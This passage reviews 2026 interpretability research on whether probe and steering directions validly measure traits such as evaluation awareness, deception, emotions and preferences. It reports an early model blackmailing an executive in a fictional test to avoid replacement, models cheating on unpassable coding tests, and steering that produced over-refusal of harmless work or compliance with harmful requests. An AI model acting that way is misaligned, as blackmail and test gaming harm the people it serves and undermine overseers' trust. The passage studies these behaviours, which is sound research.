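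Manek also reported that the best layer shifts from late to early as models get larger. To test whether Qwen had memorised the test prompts, Manek gave the models the first 60% of each prompt. They could not reproduce the rest, and they predicted the prompts less accurately than similar ones. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for Qwen's behaviour.

### Thirty-six wrappers around the same task

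Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording of the contrast affects such results. He wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six that present it as ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use one gives 36 wrappers, all containing byte-identical task text. For each wrapper, Noël built a difference-of-means direction and scored it on the 400 prompts from the earlier studies.

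The main results come from four Qwen2.5 models. The three wrappers in the table share one evaluation introduction, about a trial under live supervision, and differ only in the deployment introduction. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
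| Service behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the first wrapper, but that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

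A correlation across four models can be large by chance, so Noël checked whether each wrapper's trend would reappear on other test prompts. He split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed the slope of score against size in each half. Across wrappers, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776. Each half has only half the data, and the standard correction for this, 2r / (1 + r), raises the correlation to 0.874. So the slopes are not noise from the choice of test prompts. But the same four models appear in both halves, so the check doesn't show that a wrapper's trend would hold for other models. In the third row of the table, for example, the negative correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model.

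Noël argues that the disagreement between the two earlier studies is a wrapper effect, since both published trends fall within the range that his wrappers produce. His result shows that wording could produce either sign, but not that it did so in these two studies. Both used the same contrast questions, but Noël notes that their slopes were never directly comparable because they tested different generations of Gemma and Llama.

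The studies also handled the system prompt differently, which is another possible cause. According to *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment when they built the direction, but not when they scored new prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues gave this instruction both times. The post reports results for all four combinations on Gemma 3 models. The effect of adding the instruction when building the direction again depended on the model. It lowered the AUROC of the 1-billion-parameter model, but substantially raised that of the 4-billion-parameter model and moved that model's best layer from the first to a late one.

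### How much of the score belongs to the model

Of all the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores, Noël attributes 0.8% to the model. Most of what disturbs the ranking is the interaction between model and wrapper, which is 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items. The generalizability coefficient shows what this means for a comparison. With k wrappers and n blocks of test items it is

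Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw / k + σ²_mi / n + σ²_res / kn)

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the interaction of model and wrapper, σ²_mi the interaction of model and items, and σ²_res the remainder. A value of 1 means the averaged scores would rank the models the same way for any draw of wrappers and items, and 0 means the ranking is arbitrary. Researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. Noël obtains 0.018 with one wrapper and one block of items.

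Shares of about 0.8 for the model, 37 for model by wrapper and 2.7 for model by item reproduce the limits that he reports. (Only the first share is his; the other two come from arithmetic on the published limits.) With one wrapper and unlimited items, the terms divided by n vanish:

Eρ² = 0.8 / (0.8 + 37) = 0.021

With unlimited wrappers and the four item blocks of the study, the terms divided by k vanish:

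Eρ² = 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.7 / 4) = 0.54

Noël gives 0.541. Collecting more test prompts hardly helps. Adding wrappers helps a great deal, though on these figures even unlimited wrappers would not reach 0.80. He estimates that about nine wrappers would be enough if the models really differed as much as their published scores do. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, but the averages over his 36 wrappers span only 0.023. The estimate of nine also assumes that the wrappers are independent draws, when they were built from two sets of six introductions. Accounting for this raises the requirement to 56 evaluation introductions.

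He later repeated the experiment on two other model families, with sizes up to 32 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations with size | Positive | Model's share of variance | Eρ², one wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

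The first coefficient differs from 0.018 because Noël recomputed it using the same convention for all three families. Both signs occur in every family, and every coefficient is far below 0.80. But the model's share varies by a factor of 16, so the method does not always give 0.8%. In OLMo-2, five of the six wrappers gave a positive trend, which is some evidence that scores tend to rise with size in that family.

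The size of these numbers also depends on which introductions Noël wrote. A leaderboard benchmark and a live supervised trial are different situations, and a model might represent them differently. Some of the variation between wrappers could then reflect real differences in what the directions measure, in which case the variants would not meet the requirement that they share one construct. The private-chat introduction also states that nobody is recording, grading or scoring the conversation, so testing vocabulary appears on the deployment side of that contrast. Whatever the source of the variation, a result from one wrapper does not support a claim about evaluation awareness in general.

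### Do the directions themselves agree?

Noël also compared the directions, this time in ten models from four families. Directions built with the same wrapper from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different wrappers averaged 0.37. This is still far above chance, since two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But Noël finds that only 27.3% of the variance of the directions is common to all the wrappers. The evaluation introduction accounts for 39.9% and the deployment introduction for 31.5%.

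Agreement within a wrapper could give false confidence. A single task was enough to recover a wrapper's direction at a cosine of 0.9925, so splitting the data in half would show near-perfect stability. A researcher might then conclude that the direction was well established, when the check would show only that the same introduction has the same effect on different tasks.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories for each side of a pair. They then presented the same stories in five formats, including plain text and a reply to a user's request. Directions from different formats had average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Two directions built independently from only eight stories per side had similarities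 of 0.39 to 0.47, but still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. A direction can therefore separate stories well even if building it again would give a substantially different one.

The two findings are compatible because the studies vary different things. The story experiment uses the same format on both sides of the contrast, so the format largely cancels in the subtraction, whereas in Noël's experiment the wording itself creates the contrast. The stories also span five languages, ten genres and ten setups, so each direction already averages over many ways to express the concept. This probably explains much of the stability, and it resembles Noël's advice to use many wrappers. Scherbakov and colleagues also say that contrasting a concept with a different opposite can yield a different direction, so they treat the pair as the unit. Their results do not show how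 much a direction would change if the one-sentence description that defines each pair were reworded.

Measures of truth and deception show similar effects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares truth directions built under five prompts. The directions built under differently worded instructions were close to each other, but most had low similarity to the direction built without an instruction, so rewording an instruction may matter less than adding one. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the vectors from two ways of constructing the same difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes for an instruction to deceive were trained on four wordings of it and tested on a fifth. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.404 to 1.000,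 depending on the wording and the layer.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how prompt wording affects deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes to tell whether a model was reading a factual statement under an honest or a deceptive system prompt, varying the system prompts, facts, layers and token selections, and tested the probes on separate examples of deception. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token selection. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt explained 71.0%.

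Differences in results between prompt wordings may be a sign that deception comes in several kinds. A standard prompt pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset from a list of deception types raised this to 0.797. On one dataset, where models come under pressure to contradict known facts, a prompt about dishonesty under pressure raised it from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing prompts by their test results inflates the gain, but the prompts that worked best often matched the type of deception. Part of the variance between wordings may therefore come from measuring different constructs. If so, averaging over all the wordings would produce a stable score that mixes several kinds of deception.

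### Choices that papers leave out

Two teams can also use the same wrapper and get different scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the published procedure, all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers the maximum was taken over, whether blank tokens counted in the average, whether long prompts were truncated, and which line-ending convention the prompt file used. When he added these versions to the analysis as another facet, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, changing the line-ending convention alone reversed the sign of a main result.

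Publishing code partly solves this problem. Manek's released notebook contains two prompt layouts, with no record of which one produced the published scores. But Noël could not have shown that the difference matters if Manek had released much less material.

### A floor from directions without content

The score used in this dispute is the largest deviation from 0.5 across dozens of layers. Even a meaningless direction scores above zero, because some layer will always deviate by chance. With 200 prompts in each class and 30 independent layers, pure noise would give a calculated score of about 0.07.

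Noël built a more demanding baseline by adapting the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. The original direction averages the differences between the activations for the two answers to each question:

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The control randomly uses either aᵢ − bᵢ or bᵢ − aᵢ for each question. This removes the contrast's consistent meaning but keeps the questions, model and choice of layer the same. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt layouts, these content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 under one layout and 0.203 under the other. No model's published score exceeded the control by two standard deviations under both layouts.

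Directions without content score this well because the two classes of prompts differ greatly in their surface features. A classifier that used only which words occurred in each prompt, not their order, separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated the testing class, and "write" and "me" the deployment class. The length and special-character baselines of Nguyen and colleagues did far worse. Comparing the word classifier with the direction is not fair, since the classifier was trained on labels from this same set. But its score shows that any direction somewhat related to format or source can score well here, which agrees with Devbunova's finding about layout.

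A score near the floor does not show that the model lacks the concept. Noël ran the same check on refusal directions, and across both concepts only 3 of 11 combinations beat their floor by two standard deviations. For refusal, the AUROC was already close to 1, so a real direction had little room to beat an arbitrary one. The check shows that the scoring prompts are so easy to separate that they can't distinguish a good direction from a meaningless one. Steering experiments need a similar baseline, with random directions in place of the real one.

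### What remains of the scaling claims

The trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported has passed only a weak test, and only for the wrapper that produced it. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from picking the best of many layers, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. He could not apply the stricter control with content-free directions because it would have required running all 15 models again. He also found that two of the score files released by the two groups seem to have layers and items swapped. The sign of a published trend depends on which orientation is correct, and he contacted both groups about this.

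The evidence does not support Manek's claim that the best layer moves earlier in larger models. The AUROC is nearly the same across many layers, so small changes in the data determine which layer scores highest. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst. The best layer's depth may still shift with model size, but this method cannot show it.

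The reason for excluding Qwen is also unresolved. Contamination could explain why small Qwen models score unusually high, but so could the wrapper. In Noël's data, the small models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers. A contaminated model should score high under any wrapper, so repeating the measurement with several would help distinguish the two explanations.

Neither group appears to have published a reply. The scaling claim remains in use, and Heidari and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect evaluation awareness to persist. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) restate it in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, but also report a finding that complicates it. They asked six models with up to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations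 cited formatting or artificial-looking details. In the larger models this fell to about 60%, and more explanations mentioned known benchmarks or the purpose of the prompt. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers. But if small and large models do rely on different cues, the same score could measure mostly format recognition in small models and something broader in large ones, and a trend across sizes would then compare different things.

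Noël's study is a single-author preprint. Its main analysis uses four small models, which provide only three independent differences between models, so its variance shares are rough estimates. The comparison of directions is better supported, because it covers ten models and gave similar results when he read only the last token. He limits his conclusion to the method of measurement and takes no position on whether models represent being evaluated.

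### Testing the instrument on known values

All these checks compare one uncertain measurement with another. Engineers can calibrate a scale with weights that they already know, and researchers can do something similar by building artificial activations in which they set the true values themselves. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for a measure of how models represent words. They split the average activation for a word in a grammatical class into parts, much as generalizability theory splits a score:

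activation = overall mean + word effect + class effect + interaction

The interaction is what is specific to, say, "walk" as a verb, beyond what "walk" and verbs each contribute in general. Noise easily inflates a leftover term like this, so the team estimates each part separately in two halves of the data and counts only what the halves share.

They then generated artificial activations with known shares of each part and ran the analysis 252,000 times. With 24 observations per word and class and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate was 10.07% for a true interaction of 10% and 50.25% for one of 50%. When there was no interaction, the method falsely detected one in about 5% of runs, as intended. Raising the variance between contexts to 50 times the variance between words and classes hardly changed the results. With only eight dimensions, however, the method detected a nonexistent class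 effect in 14% of runs.

The team trained small networks on an artificial language that contained no interaction, yet the method found a small one in 45% of the runs with a non-linear network. Earlier calibration had shown that the method's false alarm rate was about 5%, so the networks themselves had most likely created the interaction.

Researchers could run a similar test for evaluation awareness by creating artificial models with known differences in the strength of a planted signal, adding wrapper effects of the size Noël found, and checking whether the usual score ranks the models correctly. Doing this before collecting real data would show how many wrappers a comparison needs. The test could not show that a direction found in a real model represents the model's recognition that it is being evaluated, because the researcher decides what the planted signal stands for.

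## Steering as a test of what a direction represents

A score can stay stable across prompt wordings and still come from a part of the activations that has no effect on the model's output. Steering tests for this by changing the activations along the direction while keeping the prompt fixed. If the model then behaves as the construct predicts, the direction affects the output through later layers.

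As in the earlier toy model, steering estimates the effect of the score on behaviour, but not the effect of the state on the score. It can still support the name given to a direction when the construct predicts a pattern of effects that few other states would produce. For example, steering with a desperation direction should make a model cut corners on an impossible task and accept worse bargains, but not affect its arithmetic.

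### Controls for a steering experiment

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task in 20% of runs, and in 40% after steering with a "desperation" direction. Almost any large disturbance might cause this increase, for instance by making honest solutions harder to find. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length.

Random directions are an easy control to beat. For a small push of strength α along a unit vector v, the change in behaviour is roughly α g · v, where g points in the direction that changes the behaviour fastest. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64 with g, so it has less than 2% of the largest possible effect. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have about six times the effect of a random one. Beating random directions shows that a direction has something to do with the behaviour, but a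 direction for anger or haste might beat them too, so directions built from other real contrasts are a harder test.

Steering in both directions helps to separate a directed effect from general disturbance. If y(α) is the rate of cheating at strength α, then

directed part = (y(α) − y(−α)) / 2

common part = (y(α) + y(−α)) / 2 − y(0)

If cheating rises from 20% to 40% under positive steering and to 30% under negative steering, the directed part of the effect is 5 percentage points (half the difference between the two rates) and the common part is 15 (the average increase). Most of the increase would then occur whether the steering was positive or negative. Behaviours with baseline rates near 0% or 100% are harder to judge because the rate has little room to fall or rise. Testing several steering strengths is better than testing one, since a real effect should normally grow with small increases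 in strength.

Researchers also need to measure behaviour that steering should leave unchanged. If steering halves a model's accuracy in ordinary mathematics, it may have damaged the model, and that damage could have caused the cheating. Repetitive or garbled text is another warning sign, especially when a judge model grades the trait, because it might score damaged text as showing the trait.

Finally, the test should measure something other than the features of the texts that produced the direction. Steering with a direction taken from stories about desperate people may well make the model use more words associated with desperation, but this shows little beyond where the direction came from. A change in how often the model cheats is more informative.

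### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because unrelated features of the text had sometimes influenced the readings.

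A check before steering compared the readings on prompts that differed only in a number. In each prompt, a user reports having taken a dose of a painkiller. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls. Vocabulary and layout hardly change between the prompts, so they cannot explain this.

The team then tested whether the vectors affect preferences. The model chose between all pairs of 64 activities, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people rated 583. They then added an emotion vector to the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity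 that had won half its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

The team repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely the vector's ordinary readings had tracked the model's preferences. This is better evidence than a comparison with random directions, because the team built all 35 vectors the same way and applied them at the same strength, so each serves as a control for the others. The experiment also connects reading with steering, which most studies test separately. But a single dimension from unpleasant to pleasant could produce the whole pattern, and this is roughly the main dimension along which the 171 vectors differ. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the vectors measure pleasantness than that they represent 35 separate emotions.

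Other experiments looked at behaviour very different from the stories. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a test in which an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that another system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, this early version resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, though the released model rarely does. Steering the early version with "desperate" increased the rate, and steering it with "calm" reduced it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass.

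When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and contained no emotional language. So the "desperate" vector can increase cheating without first making the model write emotional text. This is hard to explain if the vector represents only the vocabulary of the stories.

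Some of the other results fit the emotion words, but different results might have fit too. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, which Anthropic compares to a loss of hesitation. A decrease could have been explained as less worry about being replaced. The predictions for "desperate" and "calm" are harder to reinterpret in this way, so their success is stronger evidence.

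Sofroniew and colleagues describe their findings as "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they say the mechanisms may differ greatly from human ones. They also found no evidence that persistent activity encodes an emotional state for the assistant character. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it wrote its own response. A high reading therefore supports a claim about the model's own role only when researchers know whose situation the text at that token concerns.

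### A preference direction shared between personas

Researchers can also find a direction from a model's choices instead of from descriptions of a state. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They used many such choices to give each of 6,000 tasks a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks the task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and it beat a probe trained on a separate model's text embeddings.

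To steer Gemma, the team added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at strengths of up to 6% of the average activation length. Over this range, the share of trials in which Gemma picked the steered task went from about 1% to about 99%, while random directions of the same size had no effect. Each of the 150 task pairs appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first or second position cannot explain the result. The team chose the range of strengths to report after seeing the results, partly to exclude incoherent answers, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

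The probe learned from choices between tasks, though, and steering changed the same kind of choice. A direction that only marked a task as the one to pick would pass this test without representing how much the model values anything. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

Their less similar outcomes are more helpful. With negative steering in open conversation, Gemma refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. With positive steering, it complied with 65% of attempts at harmful requests that it otherwise always refused, but it also turned down some ordinary work as beneath it. In another experiment, they steered only one passage of a long business prompt. In 49% of trials, negative steering on a routine detail made the model raise a nonexistent ethical problem, compared with 2% when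 they steered an unrelated passage of similar length. Moving the same vector to another passage is a good control because the size and direction of the steering stay the same.

The team also gave Gemma personas with different preferences. Under an "evil" persona, the utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, yet the probe trained on the default assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Steering with the same direction moved choices from about 5% to about 95% on average across six personas. The evil persona would choose a harmless task over a harmful one when steered towards it, so the direction is unlikely to only strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

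A correlation of 0.24 is low for a measure, but the effect on choices is very large. Across personas, the direction is much better at changing preferences than at measuring them. Qwen's probe was the more accurate of the two, but the same steering methods produced no comparable change in Qwen's choices.

### Generous words and generous choices

Economic games have the advantage of measuring behaviour in dollars. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built directions for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B, using the method from earlier work on persona vectors. For altruism, they contrasted altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas. They then had the model play games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give away.

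Without steering, the model gave $15 on average. At a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55, and its justifications became more altruistic. Unlike the dilemmas, this task required the model to name an amount of money, so the direction affects more than the tone of answers.

Negative steering worked less well. At mild strengths it made the model slightly more selfish, but below −2 the model's offers in the Dictator Game and a bargaining game rose again. Strong steering in either direction therefore increased giving, as expected from a large common part. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness and altruism may not lie on one line. Another possible reason is that strong steering disrupted the model generally, since its answers also became less coherent at high strengths, and some switched between English and Chinese.

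The model's words and choices diverged most clearly for forgiveness. A judge model rated the positively steered model's answers as more forgiving in every game. But its choices became less forgiving in a game where the other player had previously betrayed its trust, a game about costly punishment, and a game about choosing partners. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious amount, around $30. The unsteered model more often expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and considered the possible gains from investing.

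The dollar amounts are not a perfect criterion either, because a cautious payment might be a mature kind of forgiveness. But the vector was extracted from answers that emphasise second chances, and it seems to have reproduced that emphasis better than forgiving behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the judge's ratings would have counted this as a success. Steering for altruism had a milder version of the same problem in a game about compensating someone for a loss. From no steering to a strength of 5, the altruism rating tripled, but the payment grew by only half.

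Sun and Zhang also built a direction for expecting altruism from others, which changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the ordinary altruism direction did. This supports a distinction between the model's own generosity and the generosity it expects from others, but the evidence comes from one small model, and the same judge selected the extraction texts and rated the results.

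### Checking against a planted answer

In these steering experiments, nobody had an independent record of the state the direction was supposed to represent. Researchers can get closer to one by specifying an interest in the text they give the model. Gilg and colleagues gave a model a ten-sentence biography and changed a single sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by something or found it painfully dull. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks. The task that matched the specified interest ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Both versions of the sentence mention the topic, so the probe must be responding to more than the topic's presence.

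To test whether steering along a direction changes evaluation awareness, researchers could first train a model to follow a harmless, easily counted habit, such as ending its answers with a particular phrase, only when it has reason to think it is being tested. If the direction represents evaluation awareness, subtracting it should stop the habit in tests, and adding it should start the habit in ordinary use. The direction should come from the model before this training, since otherwise it might represent the habit itself. The tests should also contain signs of evaluation that were absent from the training, because otherwise the habit may depend on a few familiar words.

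Even this would not establish that the direction is the only one with these effects.

### Many vectors can steer alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For small doses, the effect of steering on the model's output is approximately linear:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + α J v

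The output here is the list of logits, the scores for possible next tokens before the model turns them into probabilities. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Suppose that some vector n has no effect on the output, so that J n = 0. Then

J (v + n) = J v + J n = J v

and v + n steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of n, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

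If an output depends only on the first of two coordinates, steering with (1, 0) and steering with (1, 5) have the same effect, even though the vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Used as measures, however, the two vectors can give very different results. If two texts have activations (2.5, 7) and (2.5, −7), both score 2.5 when projected onto (1, 0), but they score 7.4 and −6.4 when projected onto the unit vector along (1, 5). Someone who chose the second vector because it steers well would report a large difference in the trait between two texts for which the output is the same.

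The proof applies only to the linear approximation, and only if a vector with no effect exists. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The proof does not establish that one n works for all prompts, which full equivalence would require. To estimate how much of the activation space has no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and found about 60 substantial dimensions out of 4,096 in a Llama model. But later layers might respond strongly to a direction along which activations seldom vary, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between variation and effect.

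Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They compared steering with a trait's vector v against steering with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. However, a small difference would be expected if v is much longer than 1, because adding a vector of length 1 would barely change it. Random directions also seldom affect a trait, which is why they serve as controls.

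Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores after steering differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This is more striking because neither vector is simply the other with noise added. Similar scores show equal steering only where both vectors move the trait well away from its unsteered level. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

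The result is less simple when the logits themselves are compared. Steering Qwen for formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7. Adding a perpendicular vector of matched length moved them by another 40.9, nearly as much as the steering had. The team stresses that replacing the steering vector v with a random vector moved the steered logits further, by 57.8. This is expected because the replacement both removes the effect of v and adds the effect of the random vector. If the two effects are perpendicular, the distance should be about √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9.

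The evidence supports only the conclusion that different vectors can have the same effect on a trait score while changing other aspects of the output, which is narrower than the proof suggests. This is still a serious problem for most steering studies, which measure only a trait score or how often a behaviour occurs. Measuring more outcomes would rule out some of the competing vectors.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract with the same central argument, lists four assumptions that could restore uniqueness: statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments, and consistency across layers. Independence would require the trait to vary separately from other properties in the data. In the toy example, sparsity means preferring the vector with more zeros, (1, 0), but which vector has more zeros depends on the choice of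 coordinates, and the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning in theory. Validation in several environments would help if the second coordinate affected the output in one of them, because (1, 0) and (1, 5) would then steer differently. Consistency across layers would rule out vectors that seem right at one layer but not at neighbouring layers. The longer paper treats the use of such constraints as an open question, so they may not work in practice.

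Successful steering still supports the claim that at least one direction with the expected effect exists. Gilg and colleagues claim no more than this for preferences, and report that several perpendicular probes track them. For measurement, the best response is to require that the same direction both reads and steers well. The vector (1, 5) would fail this test if researchers used texts whose second coordinates differ for irrelevant reasons. Several directions might still pass on the available data, but they would have to give similar scores on that data.

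### Answer labels instead of judgements

A steering vector can also change the measured answer without changing the judgement behind it. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from multiple-choice questions in which A means "taboo", B means "normal" and C means "expected". The vector is supposed to make behaviour seem more expected, and after steering, the model picks C more often. The model might now judge the behaviour as expected, or it might only be more likely to write "C", whatever the letter stands for.

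Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated these possibilities by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. If A now means "expected", a vector that changes the judgement should steer the model towards A, while one that only promotes a letter should still steer it towards C. They tested four models on NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected.

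The following table shows their results. The letter effect is the change in the model's preference for the target label's original letter over the contrasting label's original letter. The meaning effect is the corresponding change in preference between the letters that now stand for those labels. Both are changes in a log probability ratio, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
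|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original format, steering multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 100 (e^4.63), and the letter and meaning effects are identical by design. When the letters change, the letter effect stays large while the meaning effect mostly disappears or reverses. Even the 2.18 is weak evidence of a changed judgement, because "taboo" still has the letter A in that row, so a vector that lowers the odds of A also appears to lower the odds of "taboo".

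The team traced the letter effect to a small part of the vector. They found the directions that most affect the model's choice between letters, and split the vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. The effect also nearly vanished when they took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options.

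*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example of how a successful steering result can mislead. A small Llama model answered "entailment" to nearly every logic question. For instance, it wrongly accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Steering along the difference between successful and failed answers raised its accuracy on such questions from 0% to 100%. But on questions the model already answered correctly, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now often answered "contradiction" there too. The correct answer in the failing group was always "contradiction", so the vector could raise accuracy there without representing logic.

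Not every vector fails in this way. On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of moral judgements, Gao and colleagues found that the meaning effect exceeded the letter effect under all five new assignments. Qwen also followed meaning on an entailment test, while the other three models followed letters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a vector from grammar judgements could steer entailment judgements, but not when the answer format changed.

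The objection hardly applies to the blackmail results or the amounts of money in the Dictator Game, because no answer letter stands for the trait in either. The emotion vectors also come from stories without answer options. The objection matters more for the evaluation-awareness direction of Nguyen and colleagues. They balanced the letters A and B, which should prevent a bias towards either letter, but the direction might still be biased towards "yes" over "no".

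Steering vectors can also be tested on open-ended answers, but these can disagree with multiple-choice results in either direction. When Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama-2 models, a refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals in written answers. A sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic. To claim that a vector controls a behaviour, researchers need to measure that behaviour in the form they care about.

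### Doses outside the normal range

Steering can also put a model in states that it never reaches by itself, because a dose that sounds moderate as a share of an activation's total length can be extreme along one direction. If an activation of length 100 were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any given direction would be about 100/√4096 = 1.6. Adding 6% of the length, the largest dose in the preference experiment, adds 6 units, about four times that component. Adding 50%, the dose in the emotion experiment on preferences, adds 50 units, about 32 times that component, and the team did so at several layers. Real activations are far from evenly spread, however, and a meaningful direction may naturally vary by much more than 1.6 units.

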